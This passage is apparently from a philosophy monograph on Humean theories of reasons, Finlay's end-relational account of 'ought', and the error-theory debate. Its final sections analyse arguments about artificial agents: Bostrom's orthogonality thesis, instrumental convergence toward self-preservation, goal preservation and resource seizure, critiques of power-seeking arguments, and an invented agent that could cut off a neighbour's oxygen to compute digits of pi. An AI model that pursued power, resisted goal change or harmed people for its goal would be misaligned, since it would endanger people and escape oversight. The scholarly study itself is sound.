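If Street is right, Caligula isn't irrational, and we can't truly say that he is ignoring a reason. But the main complaint against torturers is that they are cruel, and Caligula is cruel because of how he treats people and why. Other people also have reason to lock him up, warn others about him and bring up their children to be nothing like him. These claims hold whether or not he agrees, and someone who follows Foot can add that he acts wrongly, whereas on Harman's view moral requirements wouldn't apply to him.

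Humeans have more trouble justifying blame. In "Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame" (1995), Williams argued that to blame someone is to treat him as having had a reason to act otherwise. Even if his other motives gave him no such reason, blame can still make sense if he cares what people think of him, because their disapproval may give him one. If he doesn't care at all, Williams thought it better to regard him as hopeless or dangerous than to blame him. This applies to the ideally coherent Caligula if no one's respect matters to him.

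Other accounts of blame make Street's view easier to defend. Strawson held that resentment responds to the ill will or indifference that people show us, and Caligula shows his victims ill will. On this account, they can resent him, and others can be indignant on their behalf, without settling whether he had a reason to spare them. A defender of Williams might say that resentment also involves a demand, and that there is no point in demanding something of someone who has no reason to comply. But the demand may still have a point for the victim, who can refuse to accept what Caligula does to her even if nothing she could say would matter to him.

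If Street is right, the victim can't truly tell Caligula that her pain was a reason for him to stop. Many people would want to include that claim in their condemnation of him, and would think the rest of the condemnation depended on it. Whether it does depends partly on what they mean by words such as "wrong" and "ought".

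## End-relational accounts of moral language

Suppose Caligula's victim tells him that her pain was a reason for him to stop. If Street is right about his reasons, her claim is false. Stephen Finlay thinks it can be true, whatever Caligula values, because of what the word "reason" means. According to his end-relational theory, words such as "good", "reason" and "ought" always relate something to an end, which speakers often leave unstated. An end is any possible outcome, whether or not anyone wants it. Relative to the end that people don't suffer, the victim's pain is a reason for Caligula to stop.

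Finlay analysed "ought" in this way in *Oughts and ends* (2008), and "good" and "reason" in his book *Confusion of Tongues* (2014). Like Schroeder, he wants to explain the normative in wholly non-normative terms.

### Three definitions

Roughly, to call something good is to say that it makes some end more likely. A loud alarm clock is good relative to the end that you catch an early train and bad relative to the end that your flatmate gets some sleep, and there is no further question of whether it is simply good.

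On Finlay's account, a reason for someone to do something is a fact that explains why it would be good if she did it. Going to the party makes it more likely that Ronnie will dance, partly because there will be dancing there. So the dancing is a reason for him to go, relative to the end that he dances. This resembles Schroeder's definition, but Schroeder requires Ronnie to want the end and Finlay doesn't. The dancing is therefore just as much a reason for Bradley to go, relative to the end that Bradley dances, though it would be silly to tell him so because he can't stand dancing. Finlay thus explains Schroeder's original contrast between the two men as a difference in which reasons matter to them.

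Finlay's account of "ought" starts from forecasts. "It ought to rain tomorrow" means that rain is more likely than the relevant alternative, which is usually that it stays dry. Advice uses the same word, he argues, with an end added to the circumstances:

On an end-relational account, "In order that e, it ought to be the case that p", where e is an end, is true if and only if p is more likely than any relevant alternative, given the circumstances and e.

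In Finlay's example, Max is trying to evade arrest, and someone says that he ought to mingle with the crowd. Suppose he has three options, with these illustrative chances of success:

| What Max does | Chance that he escapes if he does it | Chance that he did it, given that he escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Mingles with the crowd | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Slips out by the back door | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| Stays where he is | 0.2 | 0.125 |

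The definition uses the last column, which shows how likely each action is on the assumption that Max escapes. The middle column may seem more natural, since we want to know what would help Max escape, but Finlay wants "ought" to mean the same as it does in the weather forecast. He also ignores how likely Max was to choose each option, in effect treating all three as equally likely at the start, because otherwise what Max ought to do would depend on what he was inclined to do anyway. The most effective means is then always the most likely one, given that he escapes.

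Max's surest way to avoid arrest might be to kill himself, but nobody advising him would say that he ought to. Finlay replies that the adviser has in mind the end of Max escaping unharmed, or doesn't count self-destructive options as relevant alternatives.

His main argument for the theory is that one meaning covers forecasts, practical advice and moral claims, whereas rival theories need at least two. He also appeals to how people use the phrase "in order to". Suppose two people agree that Max ought not to mingle with the crowd, because he ought to face justice. One can still sensibly ask whether, in order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd, and the other can answer yes. They haven't contradicted themselves, so the phrase seems to change what they are claiming.

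Finlay's definitions are non-normative only if probability is non-normative. Chrisman, reviewing *Confusion of Tongues* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that Finlay needs subjective likelihoods as well as objective chances. Some philosophers explain subjective likelihood by how confident a person ought to be, which would make the definition of "ought" circular. Finlay rejects that account of probability. In his *Reply to Worsnip, Dowell, and Koehn* (2020), he addresses further doubts about whether his definitions reduce the normative to the non-normative.

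### How listeners identify the end

People seldom state the end with an "in order that" clause, and Finlay thinks listeners usually work it out from the context. Someone may already have mentioned it, as when we have been discussing how Max could escape. The thing under discussion may have an obvious function, as when we say how a clock or a guide dog ought to behave. Someone receiving advice will assume that the end is her own. Otherwise, listeners will assume an end that everyone present shares and cares about. Finlay (2008), in *The Error in the Error Theory*, gives the example of a rugby captain in a huddle, who doesn't need to preface each instruction with "in order to win this game".

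Moral claims often don't fit any of these cases. If I learn that Max doesn't want to escape, I will stop telling him that he ought to mingle with the crowd. But if I learn that Grover doesn't care about his health, I may go on telling him that he ought to brush his teeth more often. Moral claims are like the claim about Grover, which is why philosophers call them categorical. It is hard to see why we would keep telling a person that something serves an end if we know that he doesn't care about that end.

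Finlay's explanation relies on the difference between what a sentence means and what a speaker conveys by using it. Gregory's review of *Confusion of Tongues* (2015) gives the example of someone kicking a photocopier because it won't scan. A bystander says, "To make it scan, you have to log in first." The sentence only states how the machine works, but the bystander is plainly recommending logging in.

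Similarly, a speaker who says "you ought to" without mentioning an end talks as if the listener shared that end. When the listener obviously doesn't, she can infer that the speaker is demanding that she share it. Finlay compares this with saying, "In this family, we do not belch at the dinner table!" A parent who says this just after somebody has belched is demanding that the family not belch, even though the sentence describes its habits. Schroeder uses Grice's work on conversation to explain why true claims about weak reasons sound false, and Finlay uses it to explain how a claim about means and ends can be used to make a demand.

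### One conversation with two listeners

Suppose Katie has fallen in the street. A passer-by tells Katie's neighbour that he ought to help her. He asks why, and the passer-by explains that Katie can't get up by herself. He goes to help. Now suppose the passer-by says the same things to Liz, who replies that she doesn't care whether Katie gets up. The passer-by says, "You still ought to help her."

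| The passer-by's words | Meaning, for either listener | What the passer-by conveys to the neighbour | What the passer-by conveys to Liz |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You ought to help Katie." | Given that Katie is to be safe, your helping her is more likely than anything you might do instead. | Advice about how to serve an end he already has | The same advice, as long as the passer-by assumes that she shares the end |
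| "She can't get up by herself." | Katie can't get up by herself. | A reason that settles the matter for him | A reason that she understands and doesn't care about |
| "You still ought to help her." | The same as the first remark | (He has already gone to help.) | A demand that she care about Katie's safety and act accordingly |

Liz learns nothing new from the last remark, which has a point only because it puts pressure on her to care. If the passer-by had stated the end by saying, "In order that Katie is safe, you ought to help her," that pressure would have been gone, and Liz could have agreed and walked on.

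Sometimes the listener can't tell what the end is. When a parent says, "You ought to eat your veggies!", the child may gather only that some end makes this important. Finlay suggests that the parent may mean no more than that, and may be wrong about it or pretending. He also allows that people may use "ought" purely to exert pressure, without trying to state any fact, much as they say "How are you?" as a greeting.

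### Valuing something for its own sake

So far the end has always been something further that the action serves. But people also say that nobody ought to make innocent people suffer, without thinking of this as a means to anything. Finlay suggests that the end in such cases can be the very thing that people say ought to happen. The claim then means that, in order that nobody makes innocent people suffer, nobody ought to make innocent people suffer. This is trivially true, but so is "a fact is a fact", which people often use to make a point. On this view, someone who makes such a claim is demanding that others care about the end.

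On this account, as Gregory notes, everything is good for its own sake, since everything promotes itself. Chrisman objects that it also seems true, on this account, that Max ought to count blades of grass for its own sake. He adds that we can seriously wonder whether Max ought to live morally or pursue his own wellbeing when the two conflict, though the account would make each claim trivially true. Chrisman suggests that Finlay could say we reject the claim about grass because we don't share the preference it expresses. That would explain our reaction, but it would also mean that we are badly wrong about what we are doing when we call such claims false.

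Chrisman also doubts that probability can capture every relation between an action and an end. Someone may think that Max ought to help the needy because doing so is part of living morally, not because it leads to his living morally later. Helping the needy and living morally each make the other more likely, yet living morally seems to explain why he ought to help the needy, and not the other way round.

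### Does everyone have a reason not to torture?

Finlay's theory suggests a quick reply to the too-few-reasons objection. The critic holds that everyone, whatever they are like, has a reason not to torture children. On Finlay's view, this is true if the critic means a reason relative to a moral end, such as the end that children don't suffer. A child's pain explains why refraining from torture serves that end, whether the person refraining is a loving parent or Liz. On this view, the Humean claim that reasons depend on desires is true of their authority. According to *Errors upon Errors* (Finlay 2010), an "ought" has authority for a person only if its end or standard connects in the right way with what she cares about. Without that connection, she still has a reason, but not one that matters to her.

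If this is correct, the objection fails because it uses "reason" in two ways. The universal reason doesn't depend on desire at all, so explaining it doesn't require overdetermination, a fully rational version of Liz or an argument about what every agent must value. The explanation is also of the right kind, since it concerns what happens to the child.

But this account makes universal reasons very easy to come by. Relative to the end that children suffer, everyone also has a reason to torture them, and relative to the end that someone counts the grass in the park, everyone has a reason to count it. Hardly anyone cares about these ends, so we don't mention the reasons. On Finlay's view, moral reasons differ because most of us care a great deal about the ends they serve, such as the welfare of children.

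A critic who thought that the child's pain should matter to Liz when she decides what to do may therefore say that Finlay has changed the subject. He agrees that the pain is a reason, but denies that it has any authority for Liz. This is close to Foot's early view of etiquette, on which the rules apply to a rude guest although he has no reason to follow them. Finlay can say that the guest does have a reason relative to good manners, which may not matter to him, so Finlay and Foot deny nearly the same thing in different words.

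Finlay can reply that the critic's evidence was what we say and think about people like Liz. We say that she has a reason, and we don't take it back when we learn what she is like. His theory makes this claim true and explains why we keep making it. That is a good answer to an argument based on ordinary moral claims, but a much weaker one to someone convinced that Liz is overlooking something, because Finlay agrees with other Humeans that she isn't.

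The same is true of Parfit's man who is indifferent to next year's agony. Foot's reply did not help with his case, whereas Finlay can say that the man has a reason to prevent the agony relative to his own future wellbeing. But the man doesn't care about his future wellbeing now, so the reason has no authority for him, which is the conclusion that seemed incredible.

### The exchange with Joyce

Richard Joyce denies that moral claims can be true in the way Finlay describes. He accepts an error theory like Mackie's, and his argument, as Finlay reports it, is:

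1. By their nature, moral claims imply that there are requirements that bind people whatever they want, and that don't come from an institution with rules, such as chess or etiquette.
2. There are no such requirements.
3. So moral claims are untrue.

Finlay rejects the first step but accepts the second. He remarks that he and Joyce basically agree about what the world contains but disagree about whether it is enough to make some moral claims true.

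Joyce's best-known evidence for the first step is that we condemn criminals without asking what they want. In *The Error in the Error Theory*, Finlay replies that this shows only that our judgments aren't relative to the criminals' ends, and that they could still be relative to our own. We can agree that Charles Manson's crimes were wrong without thinking that this gave Manson an authoritative reason, just as we can agree that an apple is bad without thinking that its badness has authority for the apple. We insist on moral rules more than on the rules of chess because we care more about what moral rules protect.

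Joyce also appeals to blame, which he thinks implies that the person blamed ignored a reason that had authority for them. Finlay answers that we don't blame people merely for failing to respond to such reasons, since we don't blame them for being imprudent. He suggests that we blame people when their wrong actions come from a character that is bad by the standards that matter to us. This resembles Strawson's view that resentment responds to ill will, and it allows Caligula's victim to blame him.

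In a reply defending the error theory, Joyce imagined a judge at the Nuremberg trials who prefaced his condemnation of the Nazis with "According to our standards...". People would think the judge had said far too little, and was directing attention to his own side's feelings instead of to what the Nazis did. In *Errors upon Errors*, Finlay agrees that the judge says too little, and explains this by the missing demand. But he denies that, on his theory, moral claims are about "our standards". If the end is general human wellbeing, the judge's claim is about how the Nazis' actions affected wellbeing, not about anyone's attitudes. The judge can therefore truly say that what the Nazis did was wrong whatever standards anyone accepts.

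This is a good reply to the charge that Finlay makes morality self-regarding. It is a weaker reply to the worry about authority, because a Nazi could accept the judge's claim, understood this way, and be unmoved. Finlay concedes that in extreme cases people may want or assume more authority than the world provides. But he thinks this isn't essential to moral talk, and that Joyce should test his view on cases where less is at stake.

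#### Ships and witches

Finlay argues that moral claims could be true even if most people mistakenly assume that morality has authority over everyone. An ancient mariner sees one ship at anchor and another drifting, and says that only the second has moved. He may believe in absolute motion, which doesn't exist, but what he says is true. By contrast, when people called a woman a witch, what they said was false, because nobody has supernatural powers.

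Joyce compares morality to witchcraft because he thinks the whole point of moral talk is to refer to something with absolute authority. Finlay argues that we should look instead at the conditions under which people apply a word. They call something moving if it changes position relative to something else, and they call an action wrong if it frustrates certain ends or violates certain standards. Joyce objects that people might treat suffering and selfish intentions as evidence of absolute wrongness, as they once treated suspicious behaviour as evidence of witchcraft. Finlay answers that this is implausible because the evidence for wrongness is too varied. Torturing someone looks nothing like signing an order that authorizes torture, but the two are connected by how they affect an end we care about, the prevention of suffering.

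Finlay shows that ends probably guide our moral judgments, but not that moral words refer to nothing more. Someone could judge actions by the suffering they cause and still mean, when she calls an action wrong, that nobody may disregard that suffering. Whether she means this depends on whether she would stop calling the action wrong if she became convinced that some people could disregard the suffering without error. Some people would and others wouldn't, so "wrong" probably has no single meaning.

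Joyce also recommends that we keep moral talk as a useful fiction. This is one answer to the "Now What?" problem for error theorists, which Morris (2025) raises in *Morality*, a review of Joyce's latest book. Finlay thinks the recommendation is awkward for Joyce because it implies that moral talk can serve much of its purpose without absolute authority.

According to Jaquet's *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality* (2025), Joyce gives three independent arguments against moral facts in *Morality: From Error to Fiction* (2024). They concern naturalism, the unreliability of moral intuitions, and the claim that moral facts would require moral responsibility. Jaquet finds all three unpersuasive. Finlay's earlier work contains a reply to the last. He has some sympathy for the view that nobody is ever really blameworthy, but thinks whether an act was wrong is a separate question.

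### Disagreement, and thinking alone

End-relational accounts also have trouble explaining moral disagreement. Smith illustrates this with two philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Suppose Shinger says that a doctor ought to sacrifice one patient to save five, and Shcanlon denies this. If Shinger's claim is relative to the end of maximizing total wellbeing, and Shcanlon's to the end of acting on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, both claims may be true. Yet they seem to contradict each other. Joyce argued that people who recognized this difference in their standards would have to conclude that they had no real dispute, and that this isn't how moral argument works.

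Finlay replies that such disputes are rarer than philosophers suppose. People who argue about abortion, for example, often argue about whether a fetus is an innocent person, and assume that both sides think it wrong to kill innocent people. Members of different cultures may also share an end, such as social harmony. Many people stop arguing when they know they share no relevant ends.

Finlay thinks that when they do keep arguing, they are making conflicting demands. The doctor can't do what both want, so the two philosophers disagree in attitude even if their sentences don't contradict each other. Each puts pressure on the other by speaking as if they had a common subject. This explains why they keep arguing, but it fits less well with how they argue. Smith described them as considering each other's premises carefully and looking for mistakes, which would be an odd way to press a demand.

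Gregory raises a related worry about thought. Finlay explains categorical claims by what speakers convey to listeners. But a woman who thinks hard and changes her mind about how she ought to live isn't addressing anybody, and we would still expect her to behave differently afterwards. Conclusions about what one ought to do also tend to end deliberation. Finlay responds that thought has something like the pragmatic side of speech, since people can think sarcastically, and that some problems, including disagreement, don't arise for thought. Gregory replies that this doesn't help with the problems that do arise.

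Finlay can explain the simplest case. If someone already cares about an end, the thought that something serves it will naturally move her. A person deciding which of two ends to serve is a harder case.

### Weighing reasons that serve different ends

Suppose Sarah's mother is seriously ill. Staying at home would raise Sarah's chance of a good rest from 0.2 to 0.9, while visiting would raise her mother's chance of recovery from 0.5 to 0.7. If a reason's weight were just how much the action raised the probability of its end, Sarah's reason to stay at home would outweigh her reason to visit. In *Weight for Stephen Finlay*, Evers (2013) argues that probability alone can't determine a reason's weight. He considers a theory based on expected utility, which also takes into account how valuable the outcomes are, and then a simpler theory.

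He objects that neither theory preserves the connection between reasons and "ought". On the Balancing View, a person ought to do something if and only if her reasons, taken together, favour it. Finlay's "ought" depends on which action is most likely given the ends in question, and this needn't match the balance of reasons. For instance, relative to her mother's recovery, Sarah ought to visit even if the journey would ruin her own health and her reasons as a whole favoured staying at home. In *The End‐Relational Theory of 'Ought' and the Weight of Reasons*, Evers challenged Finlay to explain the connection in some other way or to show that it is an illusion. In the 2013 paper he suggests that Finlay might accept the loss, because in conversation someone who says that Sarah ought to visit will still normally convey that her reasons favour it. If so, the Balancing View doesn't follow from the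 meaning of "ought".

Finlay doesn't think any "ought" is independent of all ends. He holds that people weigh two ends by turning to a third. If Max hesitates between staying free and doing his duty, he may ask which would make him happier in the long run, or which he would regret less. This third end needn't be more important to him than the other two.

The difficult case is someone whose two ends conflict and who has no third end to decide between them. In Greek myth, King Cepheus has to choose between saving his kingdom and saving his daughter Andromeda. Finlay supposes that Cepheus wants only these two things, and accepts that he then can't intelligibly ask which he ought to save. He can still decide what to do. Finlay argues that even philosophers who believe in an "ought" above all ends need this distinction between asking what one ought to do and deciding what to do, because someone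 whose reasons are exactly balanced still has to choose.

The same applies to Liz, if she wants an amusing evening and cares nothing for the child. She ought not to torture him relative to the end that he doesn't suffer, but perhaps she ought to relative to the end of amusing herself. The moral "ought" takes priority for anyone who cares more about the child than about being amused. Liz doesn't, and Finlay's theory has no further "ought" by which she could be shown to be wrong.

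## Shared reasons and artificial agents with a single goal

Liz doesn't care about the child, but she is human. She wants coffee and amusing evenings, and she grew up among people who taught her what they expect. A Humean can draw on all of this when looking for a reason that she shares with everyone else. Philosophers who write about artificial intelligence have described possible agents to whom almost none of this applies.

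### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines one artificial agent whose only fundamental goal is to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely, and another that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. These are final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He allows some exceptions, since a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

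One objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would form true beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would move it to act. The Humean theory of motivation answers this objection, since it implies that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if that theory is false. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do. High intelligence might not bring the relevant beliefs with it. Or someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire.

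The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not what those minds have reason to do, so it does not involve the Humean theory of reasons. A philosopher who thinks that Katie's need is a reason for everyone, whatever they want, can accept the thesis and add that the agent calculating pi would be ignoring a reason.

Bostrom also deliberately uses the word "intelligence" rather than "rationality". By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at these. Bostrom adds that his thesis could hold even if there were moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, because a highly intelligent agent might lack the faculty needed to understand them. So his thesis doesn't refute Smith's 1994 claim that all fully rational agents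 would want the same things, since Smith could say that the agent calculating pi is intelligent but not fully rational.

### An agent with nothing else to want

Several explanations of shared reasons depend on what people have in common. Street appeals to their evolutionary history, and Schroeder to their wish for esteem. Bostrom points out that even an evolved alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, and might care about its reputation if it belonged to a social species. An artificial agent need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

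A single-goal agent also lacks the variety of desires on which Schroeder relied. The man who wants Katie to suffer presumably has other desires, such as a desire for dinner, but an agent that wants only digits of pi has no others. However, the overdetermination hypothesis requires only that an agent have one desire, so Schroeder can't exclude this agent merely because it wants so little.

### One form of argument, two conclusions

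Sharadin compares Schroeder's argument with one of Bostrom's. Bostrom thinks we can't infer an agent's final goals from its intelligence, but we can predict some of the means it will pursue. An agent can do more for its goal if it still exists tomorrow, so it has a reason to preserve itself. It will stop working for its present goal if that goal changes, so it has a reason to prevent the change. An agent that calculates digits also has a reason to acquire more physical resources, because they would help it calculate more digits. Agents have these convergent instrumental reasons almost whatever their final goals are.

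Sharadin reconstructs the argument about resources as follows:

1. There is an instrumental reason for an agent to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals.
2. Almost whatever a superintelligent agent's goals are, acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes them.
3. So almost whatever its goals are, it has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

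Bostrom's argument is very nearly Schroeder's, with the pursuit of resources in place of helping Katie. Sharadin notes that philosophers have usually hoped for welcome conclusions from arguments of this form. Kant argued that agents with limited powers will sometimes need help, whatever their aims, and so have a reason to want a world in which people help one another. Rawls listed goods that any reasonable person would want, whatever her plans. Bostrom's conclusion is alarming because people also need the resources and may get in the agent's way.

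Bostrom claims only that the reasons hold for a wide range of goals and situations, so his claim allows many exceptions. The condition of universality allows Schroeder no exceptions, or none among moral agents. A single possible agent with no reason to help Katie would therefore weaken Schroeder's conclusion but barely affect Bostrom's.

### Resources rather than what?

Sharadin's criticism starts from the view that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. He illustrates why this matters with an argument that a man has a reason to eat people because, almost whatever he wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. But the argument shows only that he has a reason to eat people rather than poison, which isn't worrying unless he has no other choices.

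The second step of the argument about resources also leaves out a comparison. If the alternative is to acquire no resources, the step is very plausible, but the resulting reason is dangerous only where an agent must choose between everything and nothing. Sharadin suggests that a guaranteed basic income, paid to artificial agents too, would prevent such choices. If the alternative is to acquire a moderate amount, the resulting reason would be dangerous, but Sharadin thinks the step is false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum now at the corner shop is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class would do worse with the million.

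The comparison gives no more support to morality. If Sharadin is right, reasons that hold almost whatever an agent wants, like the reason to help Katie rather than walk into heavy traffic, tend to be reasons to avoid something that would ruin nearly any plan, and they don't favour either kindness or conquest.

Sharadin's claim about moderate resources is convincing for the gum, but it holds only if a second dollar makes the purchase no more likely. If the price might have gone up, for example, a second dollar could make the purchase slightly more likely, and getting two dollars rather than one would then promote the goal. Sharadin could reply that the resulting reason is very weak, and he argues elsewhere that convergent reasons to do dangerous things are likely to be very weak, if they exist at all.

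### An agent that always wants more

The agent calculating pi is a harder case, because it could always use another computer. Sharadin replies that Bostrom would have to show that most of the goals a superintelligent agent might have are open-ended like this. Sharadin also argues that having vast resources is different from pursuing them, which is harder and can fail in more disastrous ways. For example, Sharadin would happily possess many millions of dollars, but would rather not pursue them.

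His own reluctance is a poor guide to the agent's. People who don't try to become rich usually have other things to do, whereas a single-goal agent minds the effort only if it means fewer digits. But the point about risk remains, and we can test it with invented numbers. Suppose a modest computer is certain to produce a trillion digits, while an attempt to seize a continent's data centres has a 5 per cent chance of producing 100 trillion digits and otherwise produces none. On Sharadin and Dellsén's account, the better plan is the one with the greater expected fit, meaning that its outcomes are on average closer to what the agent wants.

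- If closeness rises in proportion to the number of digits and reaches 1 at 100 trillion, the modest plan has an expected fit of 0.01 and the seizure 0.05. The seizure is better.
- If the first trillion digits already take the agent halfway to what it wants, the modest plan has an expected fit of 0.5, while the seizure's can't exceed 0.05. The modest plan is better.

So Sharadin is right that an open-ended goal doesn't automatically support a reckless bid for resources. But in both cases, an agent with the modest computer would do even better if it could take over another one without risk. For agents like this, his argument rules out some gambles but not the steady accumulation of resources.

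### A worked example

The same kind of agent shows what Hypotheticalism implies about helping. Suppose that a machine has only one goal, to find the trillionth decimal digit of pi by Friday. Next door, Katie is ill and depends on an electric oxygen machine, which draws on the same power supply. If the agent calls an ambulance, there is a slight chance that the crew will notice a fault in the supply and have it mended. If the agent cuts off the oxygen machine, it can use the electricity itself. These probabilities are invented for illustration:

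| What the agent does | Probability that it finds the digit | Gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.600 | 0 |
| Helps Katie by calling an ambulance | 0.601 | 0.001 |
| Harms Katie by cutting off her oxygen | 0.700 | 0.100 |

On Schroeder's baseline, helping Katie promotes the agent's one desire because it gives the agent a better chance of satisfying that desire than doing nothing would. Her need for oxygen helps explain why, since it is the reason the crew would come. So her need is a reason for the agent to help her, even though the agent feels no sympathy and wants nobody's approval. This is the kind of result Schroeder hoped for.

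Harming her also promotes the desire, and her need also helps explain why, because it is why the oxygen machine is using so much electricity. So the same need is a reason for the agent to harm her, as McPherson's conjecture about explanation would lead us to expect.

The reason to help would also disappear if calling the ambulance used a little of the agent's computing time and so lowered the probability to 0.599. If promotion is comparative, then even with the original numbers the agent has a reason to help rather than do nothing, but none to help rather than harm.

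#### Which reason is weightier?

Since the agent has both reasons, what it ought to do depends on their weights. According to Proportionalism, the reason to harm Katie is a hundred times weightier, because both reasons rest on the same desire and the gain from harming her is a hundred times greater. The strength of the desire makes no difference. On the Balancing View, the agent therefore ought to cut off her oxygen.

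Schroeder rejects Proportionalism, but one of his defences does not work for the single-goal agent. Sobel argues that when two reasons depend on the same desire, the reason for the better means is weightier. Schroeder could accept this because Liz's reasons came from different desires. All of the single-goal agent's reasons come from the same desire, so if Sobel is right, its reason to harm Katie outweighs its reason to help her.

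To resist this, Schroeder can appeal to his account of weight, on which only reasons that every deliberator shares help determine how weighty another reason is. Suppose everyone has some reason to place more weight on helping. The agent would have one because doing so would lead it to help, which gives it a better chance of achieving its goal than doing nothing. It has a stronger motive to place more weight on harming, but if Katie's friends have no reason to do that, the agent's reason is of the wrong kind and doesn't count. The reason to help would then be weightier than the reason to harm, even for the agent.

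This reply works for Schroeder only if everyone shares the reasons to help Katie but not everyone shares the reasons to harm her. If desires are so easy to promote that even an agent like this has a reason to help, most people probably have some desire that harming Katie would slightly promote. Schroeder would have to show that some people have no such desire. It is also odd for the agent's obligation to spare Katie to depend on a one-in-a-thousand chance that an ambulance crew will notice a faulty cable.

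### What the other theories imply

Idealizing the agent's desires changes very little. We can suppose that it already knows everything relevant, including what suffocation is like, and an agent with one goal has no conflicting desires to make coherent. If its reasons depend on what it would want under these conditions, it has most reason to cut off the oxygen. Smith's later theory differs because he thinks an ideal agent must want to help others and not to interfere with them. He can say that this agent falls short of the ideal and has a reason to help anyway. But that conclusion depends entirely on his account of ideal agents, since nothing the agent wants supports it.

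Markovits's argument applies to the agent only if the agent regards its digits as worth calculating. If it simply pursues them, as Liz pursues an amusing evening, it isn't committed to the importance of anyone's ends, including its own.

On Street's constructivism, if the agent makes no value judgments, it has no practical standpoint and so no reasons to help or to harm. If it judges that it has conclusive reason to find the digit, and all its other judgments follow from that one, it resembles the ideally coherent Caligula and makes no mistake when it harms Katie. The agent is even more alien than Street's Caligula, and it isn't cruel, since it doesn't care whether Katie suffers. Many people may therefore find it easier to accept that the agent overlooks no reason, but no easier to accept that Katie's suffocation doesn't count against what it does.

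On Finlay's end-relational theory, we have to choose an end to say what the agent ought to do. If we treat the three options as equally likely at the start, as he does with Max's escape, then given that the agent finds the digit, the probability that it harmed Katie is 0.700 divided by 1.901, or about 0.37, and the probability of each of the other options is about 0.32. So the agent ought to harm Katie in order that it finds the digit, and it ought to call the ambulance in order that she survives. Both claims are true, but the agent cares only about finding the digit. Telling it that it ought to help would still be a way of demanding that it care about Katie, but the demand could influence it only through its goal, for instance if the speaker could switch it off.

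### Which means are useful for most goals

Sharadin, Schroeder and Bostrom all reason from examples. Others have used decision theory to ask what an agent would probably do if we knew nothing about its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants Bostrom that an agent's desires might be like a random draw from all possible desires. He assumes that we don't expect the agent to like any one outcome more than another, and that learning how much it likes some outcomes gives us no information about how much it likes the others.

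He proves that in any single choice between two acts, such an agent is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, so it is as likely to prefer harming Katie as helping her. He also shows that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires make the first more rational and infinitely many others make the second more rational. These results are a problem for a Humean who accepts Proportionalism and hopes that everyone's reasons will favour morality on balance.

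Gallow does find some biases when such an agent has more options or faces a series of choices. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts whose results are less uncertain. In many cases it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. It also tends to favour choices that allow further choices. Suppose it is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. It will probably wait on the first day, because that day's prize is unlikely to be the one it likes best. Gallow points out that this isn't a bias towards self-preservation. If a safe option ended the game but surviving a round of Russian roulette led to another choice, the agent could be more likely to play roulette.

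Gallow's random desires are stranger than Bostrom's examples. An agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible is indifferent between two outcomes with the same number of digits, and it likes a billion and one digits slightly more than a billion. Gallow's independence assumption rules out such patterns. His results therefore show that very little follows from total ignorance about an agent's desires, but they are less informative about agents with simple goals, which Bostrom thinks would be easier to build than agents with human values.

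In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes weaker assumptions and reaches a result more favourable to Bostrom. He measures power by the range of probabilities that an agent can bring about. If one position allows everything another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If its range is wider in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival is an example, since an agent that survives can usually get what it would have got by dying if it does nothing.

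Real options seldom line up so neatly. Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power could predict such an agent's choice in every case. Take four possible outcomes, and let the agent choose between two powers:

- Power A lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each.
- Power B lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

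An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers power A, which guarantees that it will be content, because power B leaves a 1/6 chance of the bad outcome. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers power B, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. So we need to know something about an agent's goals to predict which power it would seek. The prediction is firmer when a power comes close to letting an agent bring about any outcome with certainty, because that ability serves every goal equally well. Tarsney thinks that most agents with a good chance of gaining such a power would be tempted to seek it, unless their other prospects were very good or the drawbacks very large.

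His results are the best support so far for the form of Schroeder's argument, since they identify something that almost any desire would favour, namely being able to do more. But this has no particular connection with Katie. Tarsney also notes that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with any topping that another suggested, each has complete power over the order. But when agents want different things and won't give way, more power for one tends to mean less for others.

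### From useful means to behaviour

An agent may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject often conflate. The first is that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. The third, which is needed to predict a catastrophe, is that they are likely to pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

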